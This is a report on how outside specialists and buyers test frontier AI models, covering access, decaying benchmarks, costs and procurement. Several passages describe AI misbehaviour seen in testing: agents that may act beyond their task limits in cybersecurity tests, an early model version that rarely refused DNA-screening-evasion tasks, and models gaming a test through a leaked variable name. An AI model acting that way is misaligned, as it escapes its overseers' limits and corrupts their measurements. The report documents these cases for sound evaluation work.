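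Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and set out its conditions for resuming them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). By default, an evaluator must run these tests in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and must verify the seal before each evaluation. Before the main test, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, and should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task are more likely to try something outside its limits. The instructions must state what the model may and may not do, and a monitor must watch the whole run and stop it if the model breaks those rules.

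These conditions make sense, since even a national institute and a specialist security firm had incidents, but meeting them takes engineers that a small group of practitioners probably lacks. Anthropic applies them in full only to cybersecurity tests that evaluators run on their own systems. They don't apply to customers who use a model with its safeguards on, such as Claude Fable 5, so a law school that tests Fable 5 on tenancy disputes doesn't have to meet them. The post has no comparable list for biology tests, though Anthropic is preparing one for outside partners who use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cybersecurity safeguards.

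Labs could do more of this work themselves. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab keep the model on its own servers and give evaluators temporary, logged accounts, or have them work on its premises. This would take up the lab's staff time, but specialist groups wouldn't each have to build a secure laboratory.

### Who gets in

Outside access was much rarer in 2024. The blog AI Lab Watch complained that year that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, though many people assumed it had regular early access. The blog found one recent case of a lab sharing an unreleased model with an evaluator, in which Google DeepMind gave the British institute access to Gemini, but only with the model's safety training in place.

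That complaint no longer applies to a small group of organisations. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, carried out full pre-release assessments and licensed its tests to several labs. It also supplied lists of dangerous biological topics that labs used to filter training data, so its biologists influenced some models well before testing. METR and Apollo have had access to OpenAI's reasoning traces since GPT-5. The American and British state institutes also get deeper access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they could test prototypes of its safeguards before deployment.

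Most other evaluators have roughly the access METR had in 2024. As of December 2025, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most had the same access as ordinary users. Those with more access specialise in AI, security or biological weapons, the risks covered by the labs' safety frameworks. OpenAI gives biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming as examples of what its independent evaluations cover. A law school with a good test of legal advice has little to offer on any of these.

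Individual professionals can get access by invitation. OpenAI asks subject experts to try a model on tasks from their own work and rate it in a survey. It also has standing groups of advisers on medicine and well-being. These experts contribute their knowledge, but OpenAI chooses them and writes the survey.

### Routes for a hospital, a law school or a process engineer

The most open route is a grant for using public models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, academics, research organisations and nonprofits that do research can apply for up to $1,000 in credits, which last for a year. A law school and many hospitals would qualify. A process engineer at a chemical company probably wouldn't, and would have to find a university partner or pay.

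OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for their credits. This is slow compared with the pace of model releases. GPT-5.6 Sol had its limited release on June 26, 2026, and Astra followed on September 3. A team that applied in July to test Sol would have had its application reviewed in September and received its credits in October or later, when Sol was no longer the leading model.

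For a set of short questions, $1,000 in credits can be more than enough to run the test. Suppose the engineer has 150 questions about pressure valves and asks each one ten times. At five cents an answer, the test costs $75. If each question takes two hours to write and check, at $100 an hour, the engineers' time costs another $30,000, which the credits don't cover.

On agent tasks, however, a model's performance can depend on how many tokens (the units of text for which labs charge) it is allowed to use. When the AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on a cybersecurity exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the model's performance improved by up to 59%. A hospital that tested an agent on a small budget could therefore easily underestimate what the agent can do. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, each 100-million-token attempt would cost $500, so the grant would pay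 for two.

Other programmes offer more use of the same public products. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a plan for 100,000 free places, and Anthropic has offered free Claude access to 10,000 scientists. OpenAI also has a safety fellowship with a stipend and credits, whose fellows can produce a benchmark but get no access to internal systems. An earlier OpenAI invitation, *Early access for safety testing*, went further by letting safety and security researchers apply in December 2024 to test the company's next models before release. A similar call for clinicians or lawyers would give them the early access they most need.

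Specialists who test a public model also risk losing their accounts, because a virologist's questions can look like a criminal's. Researchers in OpenAI's access programme must still follow its usage policies, and anyone who believes a suspension was a mistake has to appeal. A team that loses its account halfway through a study may be unable to finish before the lab replaces the model.

Existing policies for reporting flaws don't fit most tests by professionals. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical weaknesses in the company's computer systems, such as a misconfigured server, but not a pharmacist's finding that Claude gives a wrong dose. In the terms of its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports eventual publication but asks researchers to wait for its written permission before disclosing anything.

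Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that speakers at a workshop run by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators. For that protection to be useful, labs would have to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and not to close their accounts. Labs would also need a way to check who these people are, or anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. Virologists and security researchers would benefit most, since their questions are the most likely to trigger a ban. Neither promise would let a hospital team begin testing before a model's launch.

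## Why do small evaluation projects stop being usable?

A hospital or university team that gets access to a new model also needs a test that still works on it. A test can stop being useful when models score too high, its answers get into their training data, its software no longer runs, someone finds flaws in its tasks, or its builders leave or run out of money. The 2026 system cards include examples of the first four problems but rarely the fifth, since a lab has little reason to mention a test that nobody maintains.

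### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. HealthBench Consensus, a variant of OpenAI's health test, is saturated. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists scores for five models, all between 95.1 and 95.6. Astra beats GPT-5.5 by almost 13 points on HealthBench Professional but scores 0.1 points lower than it on Consensus.

Scores can also stop rising well below 100%. Scores on the main HealthBench rose only from 56.5 for GPT-5.5 to 58.3 for Astra, and OpenAI thinks they are approaching a noise ceiling. Above such a ceiling, differences in score mostly reflect disagreement among doctors or mistakes by the grading model, so a better answer doesn't get a better score.

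OpenAI is also considering retiring two of its biology tests, the Gryphon tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, because they may be saturated. The case for retiring the Gryphon set is fairly clear, since Astra scored 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and past models did about as well. The case for retiring TroubleshootingBench is less clear, since Astra scored 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes, and so got more than a third of the questions wrong either way. Those questions may be too ambiguous for anyone to answer reliably, or the model may still have room to improve. OpenAI could find out by asking biologists to check a sample of the wrong answers, and it should publish the result if it drops the test.

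TroubleshootingBench was still in use eight weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, has a section on TroubleshootingBench but no section named for the tacit-knowledge set.

Whether a saturated test is worth keeping depends on its purpose. If every new model passes a test of dangerous knowledge, the test no longer helps a lab decide which models need safeguards. A test of ordinary professional errors can remain useful. If every current model warns about the warfarin interaction, a lab can't use a pharmacist's question about it to rank them, but can use it to detect a future model that no longer gives the warning. OpenAI already does something similar by checking that each new model resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that testers found earlier.

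### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. This can happen without any cheating, such as when a team publishes its questions for others to use, someone discusses the answers on a forum, and a lab's web crawler collects both. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include any test that was online by that spring.

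Contamination is hard to prove from a score, but it sometimes shows in a model's working. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. OpenAI reports that in one task Astra received the details of a flaw from 2023, failed to exploit it, and then took control of the program using a different flaw it recalled from 2024. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI believes such memories may have inflated the score.

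OpenAI responded by building a second version from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on it, so memory alone does not explain the improvement. A small project would struggle to run this check, which requires a supply of new tasks and someone to turn them into a test within weeks.

Test builders can encrypt the questions or add a unique string of characters that lets a lab find the questions in its training data and remove them. Both precautions are easy, but the second works only if labs look for the string and people include it when they copy the questions. OpenAI and Gryphon kept the Gryphon set free of contamination by never publishing it. Models still saturated it, since they can learn the underlying biology from other sources.

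### Software that no longer runs

Even well-known tests can be hard for outsiders to run. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from research and interviews. The results of most benchmarks were hard for other people to replicate, and most benchmarks didn't report whether differences between scores were statistically significant. The researchers prioritized commonly used benchmarks, so small specialist projects might well have done worse.

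Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers tried each one independently and gave up if it didn't work after four hours. Only 39% ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation instructions. The 39% figure appears to count four benchmarks with no public code as failures; without them, the share would be about 44%. The repositories showed no significant improvement over the period.

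Tests often break when other people change the software they depend on. For example, a test may use OpenAI's Python library to send questions to a model. If the test's builders didn't specify a version of the library, anyone who installs the test later gets the newest one. Version 1.0 of the library stopped some older programs from running. Users can repair the code themselves, but if they do it differently, two papers can report different scores on supposedly the same test.

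Builders have a practical reason to keep their code usable, because other researchers cited benchmarks with ready-to-use code more often. Benchmarks whose code needed modifications had no such advantage. This is only a correlation, and well-known authors also got more citations, but a lab that has days to test a model will probably skip a benchmark whose code takes an afternoon to repair.

Tests that depend on live outside services can also change whenever those services do. For example, a pharmacy test might let the model search an online database of drug interactions, which can be updated at any time. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measured this decay by repeating 246 recorded sequences of tool use on live servers. At most 26% of the calls had broken, counting every unexplained failure as a permanent break. In an earlier run, nine of ten Wikipedia sequences failed because the researchers sent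 requests too quickly and hit a rate limit. A team without an engineer could easily mistake such an error for a decayed test or a failure by the model.

### How a software update reversed two virology scores

Software can need updating even when it still runs. Newer models have settings for how much they think before answering, which Anthropic's old program for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) didn't support. The update to support these settings reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in Anthropic's September 2026 card. The table adds the score for Mythos 5.1.

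| Model | Old software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

Someone who tracks progress from one card to the next could easily mix the two columns. Mythos 5.1 scores one point lower than Mythos 5 on the updated software, but appears to be two points better if its score is compared with Mythos 5's old one. Its 0.58 is three points higher than Opus 5's score on the same software, but slightly lower than Opus 5's old score.

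The arithmetic supports Anthropic's view that differences of this size are meaningless. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend comparing two models question by question. The standard error of the gap between them is then

SD / √N,

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions and N is the number of questions. Suppose that two models get different results on a fifth of VCT's 322 questions. The standard deviation is then about 0.45, the standard error is about 0.025, and the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.05 either side of the measured gap. Opus 5's lead of 0.03 and Mythos 5's later lead of 0.04 would both be too small to distinguish from a tie. Averaging repeated trials, as Anthropic does, removes some of this uncertainty, but not the part that comes from having only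 322 questions.

Anthropic also judges that the new software gives results equivalent to the old. The average score for the two models fell only from 0.575 to 0.57, which fits that judgement, but two models are a small sample. The update doesn't affect the safety verdict, because every score is far above Anthropic's threshold.

On other tests, the harness can make a large difference. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. A trend line from an older model's score with the standard harness to Astra's score with the adapter would mostly reflect the adapter's effect.

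The safest way to change a test's software is to run several older models on both versions, as Anthropic did with two models, and to start a new series of scores. The older models have to be run soon after the change, because labs eventually withdraw them. Readers also need to check which version of a test a score comes from. Ten of the tests named in the capabilities chapter of Anthropic's September card have a version number or a word such as "Corrected" or "Verified" in their titles.

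### Flaws in the tasks

A test can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which of them would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but OpenAI didn't tell the models this. Some unfinished versions of its models inferred this from a variable name in the test's software that included "single_true".

If a model gets credit only for selecting exactly the right set of proteins from five candidates, a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, because there are 32 possible selections. The clue that there is only one binder reduces these to five, so a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. That is two-thirds of OpenAI's 30% threshold, and it requires no knowledge of biology.

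The finished Astra scored 0.0%, so the leak evidently didn't inflate its result. But OpenAI retired the test because it could no longer trust a high score from a later model. It had found the leak by reading transcripts of the models' attempts. When a lab runs an outside group's test in-house, the specialists who wrote the test may never see the transcripts that would reveal such a flaw.

OpenAI dropped another test because it relied on other AI models to grade the answers. The model being tested had to design DNA sequences that would bind strongly to certain proteins, and the grading models predicted how well each design would work. Nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a model had learned more biology or had learned to imitate the grading models' mistakes.

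Anthropic has similar doubts about SecureBio's DNA-screening test, which it plans to drop. The automatic grader may reject some designs that could work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus. All the models Anthropic tested got full marks on two of the five criteria. They differed only on the other three, which concern whether the DNA would assemble properly, and Anthropic isn't confident that those differences would matter in a real laboratory.

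This is a good reason to stop using the score as a measure of ability, but screening tests can still show whether a model refuses to help. SecureBio ran its own screening-evasion benchmark on GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off rarely refused the task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second layer of protection. Still, a test built by biologists led to a change in a model before launch, and its usefulness depended little on whether the designs would have worked in a laboratory.

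A flawed test can need continuing repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls the backlog of repairs "benchmark maintenance debt" and traces it to three recurring sources: problems in the software environment, instructions that don't match what the grader checks, and tasks that drift after release. For example, a tax test's instructions might ask for whole dollars while its grader accepts only answers to the cent, and the test would drift when the law changed. The researchers built a tool to audit tasks for these problems and used it to revise Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, into version 2.1.

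A tool like this can flag a suspicious tax question, but a tax adviser still has to decide whether the answer is right. Labs can help by sending corrections to the people who maintain a test. When OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity test, sometimes misidentified the cause of a flaw, it built a better grader and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

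### People and money

Each of these repairs depends on someone still being responsible for the test. That responsibility can lapse when a doctoral student graduates, a grant ends, or a doctor who wrote the questions returns to full-time clinical work. The files stay online, so a visitor may not notice that nobody maintains them.

Abandonment seems to be common. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 tools for testing whether AI models cope with altered or hostile inputs. Only five had code changes in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Another 22 were inactive, and one was formally archived. The study warns against treating a project's age or past popularity as evidence that it is still maintained.

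An inactive tool may still work, since finished software doesn't need a change every six months. These tools also come from machine learning, and tests built by doctors or lawyers could have a different record. That record is probably not much better, though, because a legal clinic or hospital department is less likely to employ someone who can repair the code.

In *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues recommend modest maintenance practices, such as checking regularly that the code works, giving users a way to report problems, and naming a contact person. They also ask builders who stop maintaining a test to say so wherever they published it. That notice would take minutes to write and could keep a lab from relying on an outdated answer key.

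### What it costs to keep a test current

VCT has 322 questions, so asking each one ten times produces 3,220 answers per model. Suppose that each question uses 1,500 input tokens, including any image, and each answer uses 5,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning. In November 2026, Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. At those prices, the cost per model is

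3,220 × (1,500 × $8 + 5,000 × $40) / 1,000,000 = about $683.

A virology team would probably need approved access to Mythos, because Fable's filters could block many of the questions.

People's time is likely to be the larger expense. The table estimates a year's upkeep for a test of this size, assuming all labour costs $100 an hour. The assumptions are illustrative and don't describe SecureBio's actual budget.

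| Work | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | 12 new models | $8,200 |
| Replacing a tenth of the questions | 32 questions, six hours each to write and review | $19,200 |
| Getting expert scores for the new questions | Five specialists per question, 20 minutes each | $5,300 |
| Repairing the software | Two weeks of an engineer's time | $8,000 |
| Total | | $40,700 |

Running the models accounts for only a fifth of the total cost. If each answer took 20,000 output tokens, running the test would cost about $31,400 a year and make up roughly half of the total.

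A large lab can easily afford about $41,000 a year, but that is a serious commitment for a university department, which may find it easier to get a grant for a new test than for repairs to an old one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which introduces a shared database of test results, describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but no single organisation has enough incentive to build alone.

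### Shared collections

Putting many tests in a common collection is one way to spread the work of maintaining them. The UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created Inspect Evals, which held more than 70 tests in July 2025. All of them run on the UK institute's Inspect software, so a user who has learned to run one can run the others.

Abbas and colleagues, who helped to maintain the collection, explain how volunteers add tests in groups that each run for five weeks. A technical project manager oversees five to ten engineers, who plan each conversion, write the code and check one another's work. They then run leading models on part of the test and compare the scores with the published ones. They must investigate any difference of more than 5%, which happens fairly often because the original builders haven't published details such as the exact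 model settings.

Checking everything would be expensive, so volunteers often limit a run to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions. On the assumptions above, one pass through VCT would cost about $68, so ten passes would exceed the $100 limit. Maintainers also have to repeat the manual checks when someone updates a test. This work took up a lot of their time, and they hoped to automate more of it.

A collection like this could spare a group of doctors most of the software work, but it might not accept their test. Its maintainers favour tests that already have citations, come from major labs or academic groups, and involve agents doing tasks instead of answering simple questions. They also try to fill gaps in subject coverage, which could help a specialist project. None of the collection's nine categories in 2025 was medicine or law, although tests on those subjects could fit under a general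 category such as knowledge.

The engineers can't replace the original specialists either. They can make a haemophilia question run on a new model, but a haematologist has to notice when the recommended treatment changes. Errors also spread further through a popular collection, because everyone who uses the converted test gets them.

Funding remains a weakness. The institute paid for development and maintenance, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the volunteer programme. A shared collection needs fewer grants than 70 separate projects would, but many tests could go unmaintained at once if a major funder withdrew.

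*Every Eval Ever* deals with a different part of the problem by storing results. Contributors can't overwrite a record after the project accepts it and must publish corrections separately. If two groups get different scores for the same model, the database keeps both, along with information about how they ran the test. Such a database could hold both VCT scores for Opus 5, and a researcher in 2028 could see why they differ.

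### Private and renewed questions

Keeping questions private is the simplest protection against contamination, but it also keeps away outsiders who might find mistakes or maintain the code for free. Shared collections of evaluations had trouble with private tests when Abbas and colleagues described the problem, because there was no standard, trusted way to run them. A small team that keeps its questions secret therefore has to test every new model itself or trust each lab with a copy.

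Regularly replacing the questions reduces contamination, and also reduces saturation if the new questions are harder. In some professions, new material appears regularly. Lawyers could write questions about recent judgments, and accountants about each year's tax changes. But someone has to write and check the questions. On the assumptions above, replacing all 322 VCT questions would cost about $193,000, not including the cost of recruiting specialists for a new baseline. The old expert scores would no longer apply, and the new questions might be easier or harder. A team that replaced a tenth of the questions each year could use the other nine-tenths to compare models over time, though those questions would continue to leak and age.

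Unpublished research is a third source. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an exploratory test built from 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it supports a hypothesis. It can't have memorised results that only the academics knew. Practising scientists produce unpublished results in their ordinary work.

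But with only 21 results, each one accounts for almost 5% of the test. The questions also become unusable once the academics publish their papers, which they will want to do as soon as they can. OpenAI would then have to find more scientists willing to share unpublished work, and a small project would have to do the same without a large lab's money or reputation.

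## Do hospitals, law firms and governments use these tests when they buy AI?

Customers could make a lab fix a model that misses tax deadlines or confuses two drugs, even though no safety framework requires it to. If a hospital group refuses to buy a product that fails its pharmacists' test, the seller loses the sale, and the lab whose model the product uses may lose money too.

Buyers can use these tests to influence suppliers only under three conditions. The buyer has to spend enough for the supplier to care. Every supplier has to take the same test in the same way, or one with a bad score can blame the set-up. Another supplier also has to do better, because otherwise the buyer can't credibly threaten to leave. A national health service could meet all three conditions, while a clinic with two doctors would probably have to buy through a larger group.

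### How scores enter the choice of a model

The best baseline is *More than Marketing?* (2024), for which Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they used benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it used. One interviewee called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another described colleagues working late before a release to find a different version of a model because the results had disappointed them. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

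This asymmetry makes sense because a model that fails simple questions about doses will probably make mistakes with real patients, while one that passes may still fail in ways the questions don't cover. Specialists who want to influence buyers may therefore do better with a test that bad products clearly fail than one that ranks the good products.

Many of the interviewees who worked on products found public benchmarks too different from their uses and built their own. One company had its staff check outputs by hand because no benchmark covered the data its customers cared about.

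The sample was small, and the researchers recruited some participants through others. Most participants build or study AI. Only one was a nurse, and none was a hospital's purchasing manager, so the study is better evidence about product teams than about buyers.

More recent interviews also suggest that organisations rely on their own specialists. *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) draws on interviews with groups that build and deploy AI in health, justice and social services. At Intelehealth, a telemedicine non-profit, physicians until recently reviewed most of the AI's diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The organisation has started using language models trained on those reviews as judges, and it treats how much doctors edit the AI's output as a sign of quality. At Adalat AI, which works on court backlogs, legal experts put together the examples of correct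 output that engineers aim for. The teams found expert review slow and costly but saw no way to avoid it in high-stakes work.

### Ontario's AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. In April 2025, the procurement agency Supply Ontario opened a list of approved scribes for health-care providers in the Canadian province. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency chose them.

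The agency gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a consultation. Medical professionals from the health organisations OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each product's notes were accurate and complete. Their judgement was worth 20 points out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 89 |
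| Security controls and documents | 93 | 55 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as handling several speakers | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Bidders needed 371 points overall, with no minimum score for accuracy. The average approved vendor would have passed without its 12 accuracy points, so the doctors' test could have decided the outcome only for bidders close to 371 points.

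All 20 approved vendors' products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine added information that nobody in the recording had mentioned, such as a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings.

Ontario was in a strong position to influence its suppliers because it had potential customers across the province, a common test and at least 20 competing products. It gave up most of that influence by giving accuracy one-eighth the weight of a presence in Ontario.

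The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is a weak defence, because such tests are meant to predict what will happen in appointments. A better defence is that OntarioMD told doctors to check the notes, although the province didn't require the software to make them confirm that they had.

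Two recordings are also too few to show how often a product gets a drug wrong. The vendors ran the test themselves, so they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best notes, though they had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes. And the products may have improved, since the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025, as the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes. These are good reasons to repeat the test with more recordings and under supervision. The auditor recommended live demonstrations, more weight for accuracy and a minimum score in future purchases. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the five recommendations addressed to it and partly agreed with the other.

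The auditor presents England as a stricter example because, under guidance there, NHS organisations should use only scribes registered as medical devices. But NHS England also relies heavily on suppliers' own declarations. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face to face care* (2026) announced a "self-certified" registry of 19 suppliers in January. The list later grew to 30, but NHS organisations can't buy through it, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. Local NHS organisations make their own checks and decisions. If each one tests scribes differently, or doesn't test them at all, the NHS loses the advantage of being a single large customer.

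### Law firms

Law firms don't have to publish how they choose software, so there is much less evidence about them. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) cites a 2024 press report that lawyers at the firm Paul Weiss had spent more than a year trying out a custom-built legal assistant. The firm apparently did not rigorously measure whether the tool made its lawyers more productive, so it had no score on which to base a purchase, though it may have introduced one since.

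A law firm could also compare products on a shared test, such as those from Vals AI, but no firm appears to have said publicly that it bought or rejected a product because of the results. Some of the most detailed comparisons of models for legal work come from Harvey and Legora, which sell software to law firms. They have good reason to choose a model that works, but less reason to tell a client that a rival's product is better.

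Firms could get around this by testing products together. If ten firms each wrote 20 tasks in their own specialties, they would have 200 tasks and far more buying power than any one firm has alone. They would have to invent the facts or disguise them well, since real files would reveal confidential client information.

Some contracts don't let the customer test the product. Ho and colleagues describe a prominent law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence that prohibited any "test or review". The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have underestimated its bargaining power, or that the vendor may have put the clause in its contracts by default.

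### Testing rights in US government contracts

The US government has gone further in writing evaluation into its purchasing rules. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that new contracts for language models must include terms on two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also ask vendors for model or system cards with benchmark scores, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

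This gives labs a commercial reason to keep publishing scores, but vendors can choose flattering ones. Hickok (2026) criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies, proposed a stronger contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would let the government use its own benchmarks to test a deployed AI system at any time, and would require the contractor to supply the tools to run them automatically. The government could suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with any performance problems.

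The draft lets the government write the test but doesn't require specialists to take part. A benefits office could have its caseworkers write questions about eligibility, or it could leave all of the work to a software team. The draft also doesn't set a passing score, so officials would have to decide after each test whether the result was bad enough to act on. Because the test would come after the purchase, officials could use it to end a contract but not to choose the vendor.

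A large customer can also push a lab towards weaker safeguards. The same draft would bar the system from refusing government requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". That phrase could cover some of the refusals a lab has trained into its model, including ones it added because of specialists' findings.

The March text never became a final rule. In June, GSA asked for comments by August 3 on a revised clause that focuses on protecting data, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

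### Why results seldom get back to the lab

Even when a buyer runs a good test, the lab that made the model may never learn the result.

Privacy is one reason. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* bars approved vendors from using patient information to improve their models, even with names and other identifying details removed. The only exception is for information used solely to benefit the same clinician. GSA's March draft also prohibits training on government data, treats the government's benchmarks as such data, and lets officials keep them secret. This helps keep the tests out of training data, but a lab that learns only that its model failed has little information about what to fix.

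Ontario's two recordings were simulated, so it could send them to a lab with the doctors' comments without exposing patient information. It would then need new recordings for the next round, because vendors could practise on the old ones.

Buyers also test whole products, which makes it hard to trace an error to the model. Suppose an AI scribe writes "hydralazine", a blood pressure drug, when the doctor said "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. The speech recognition may have misheard the word, or the language model may have changed it while summarising, but the hospital sees the same wrong note either way. Fuletra and You found similar uncertainty in other products, where people may stop using a tool because of the model, the design or their own expectations.

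Finally, many buyers have no contract with the lab. None of the 29 companies on Supply Ontario's list is OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A clinic that finds an error can complain to its scribe vendor, which may fix it with a new instruction or switch to a different model. If the vendor switches, the lab loses some revenue but may not learn why. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB warned agencies that when they buy through another company, getting information or a fix depends on the developer's "willingness" to collaborate.

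GSA has proposed a way to reach developers through the contract. Its June proposal would extend the clause's requirements to companies that never signed the main agreement, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A health service could likewise use its contract to require its scribe vendor to report serious errors to the lab that supplies the model.

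Vendors can also be the best way for buyers to reach the labs. Harvey has early access to some models and knows what its clients complain about. A hospital that can't get a lab's attention might get results by persuading a vendor in that position to add the hospital's cases to the pre-release tests.

### A legal duty to keep evaluating

Ho, Martin and Tagal want buyers to test AI throughout its use, and they argue that US agencies already have the legal authority to do so. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report their results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan studies of their programmes. Procurement rules let agencies ask for prototypes, inspect what they buy and make contractors show that it meets the agreed standard.

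Under the proposal, the amount of testing would depend on the risk. The agency would report performance measures for every AI project each year. Contracts could add continuing quality checks, preferably by an independent evaluator. For high-stakes systems, the agency would run a pilot or a randomised trial comparing staff with and without the tool.

A trial can show whether a tool improves the work, which a benchmark can't. Colorado's labour department took part in a trial of an AI assistant that helped staff gather facts about benefit claims. Staff liked the assistant, and it may have made their decisions more consistent, but it didn't save time compared with the control group. An agency that relied on a satisfaction survey could have bought the tool expecting it to save time.

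The main practical difficulties are money and staff. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees but fewer than five full-time evaluation specialists. A central government unit that had completed over 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing academics for temporary posts and setting up a charitable fund and an independent non-profit to run trials.

Agencies also tend to choose measures that make them look good. US customs officials reported beating every target for a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, but none of the targets concerned false alarms. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan doesn't mention AI. These examples show why better evaluation is needed, but they also weaken the argument that existing law is enough, because agencies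 have had much of this authority for decades and have often used it to produce paperwork.

Some of the strongest requirements for AI are in OMB memos, which a new administration can withdraw. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress or OMB make "no testing" clauses unenforceable in government contracts for high-stakes AI. This would cost very little and would help agencies that lack the law school's bargaining power.

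Trials are also slow, and the model could easily be replaced before a six-month trial ends. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Thirty days is too short for a trial, but long enough for caseworkers or doctors to test the new version on a prepared set of difficult cases. An agency could hold one trial to find out whether the tool helps its staff, then use the specialists' cases to check each replacement model.

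## Do laws and regulators make labs use outside specialists' tests?

Usually only a law can force a lab to let outsiders test a model before release, although a hospital can test an AI product before buying it. Some new laws regulate the companies that develop the most capable models, regardless of how customers use the models, and give outside specialists a role in assessing a few catastrophic risks. Older laws regulate products that do a profession's work, such as diagnosing an illness or prescribing a drug. These laws can give a doctor's judgement much more force than the new ones do, but they may not cover a general chatbot.

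### Europe's code of practice

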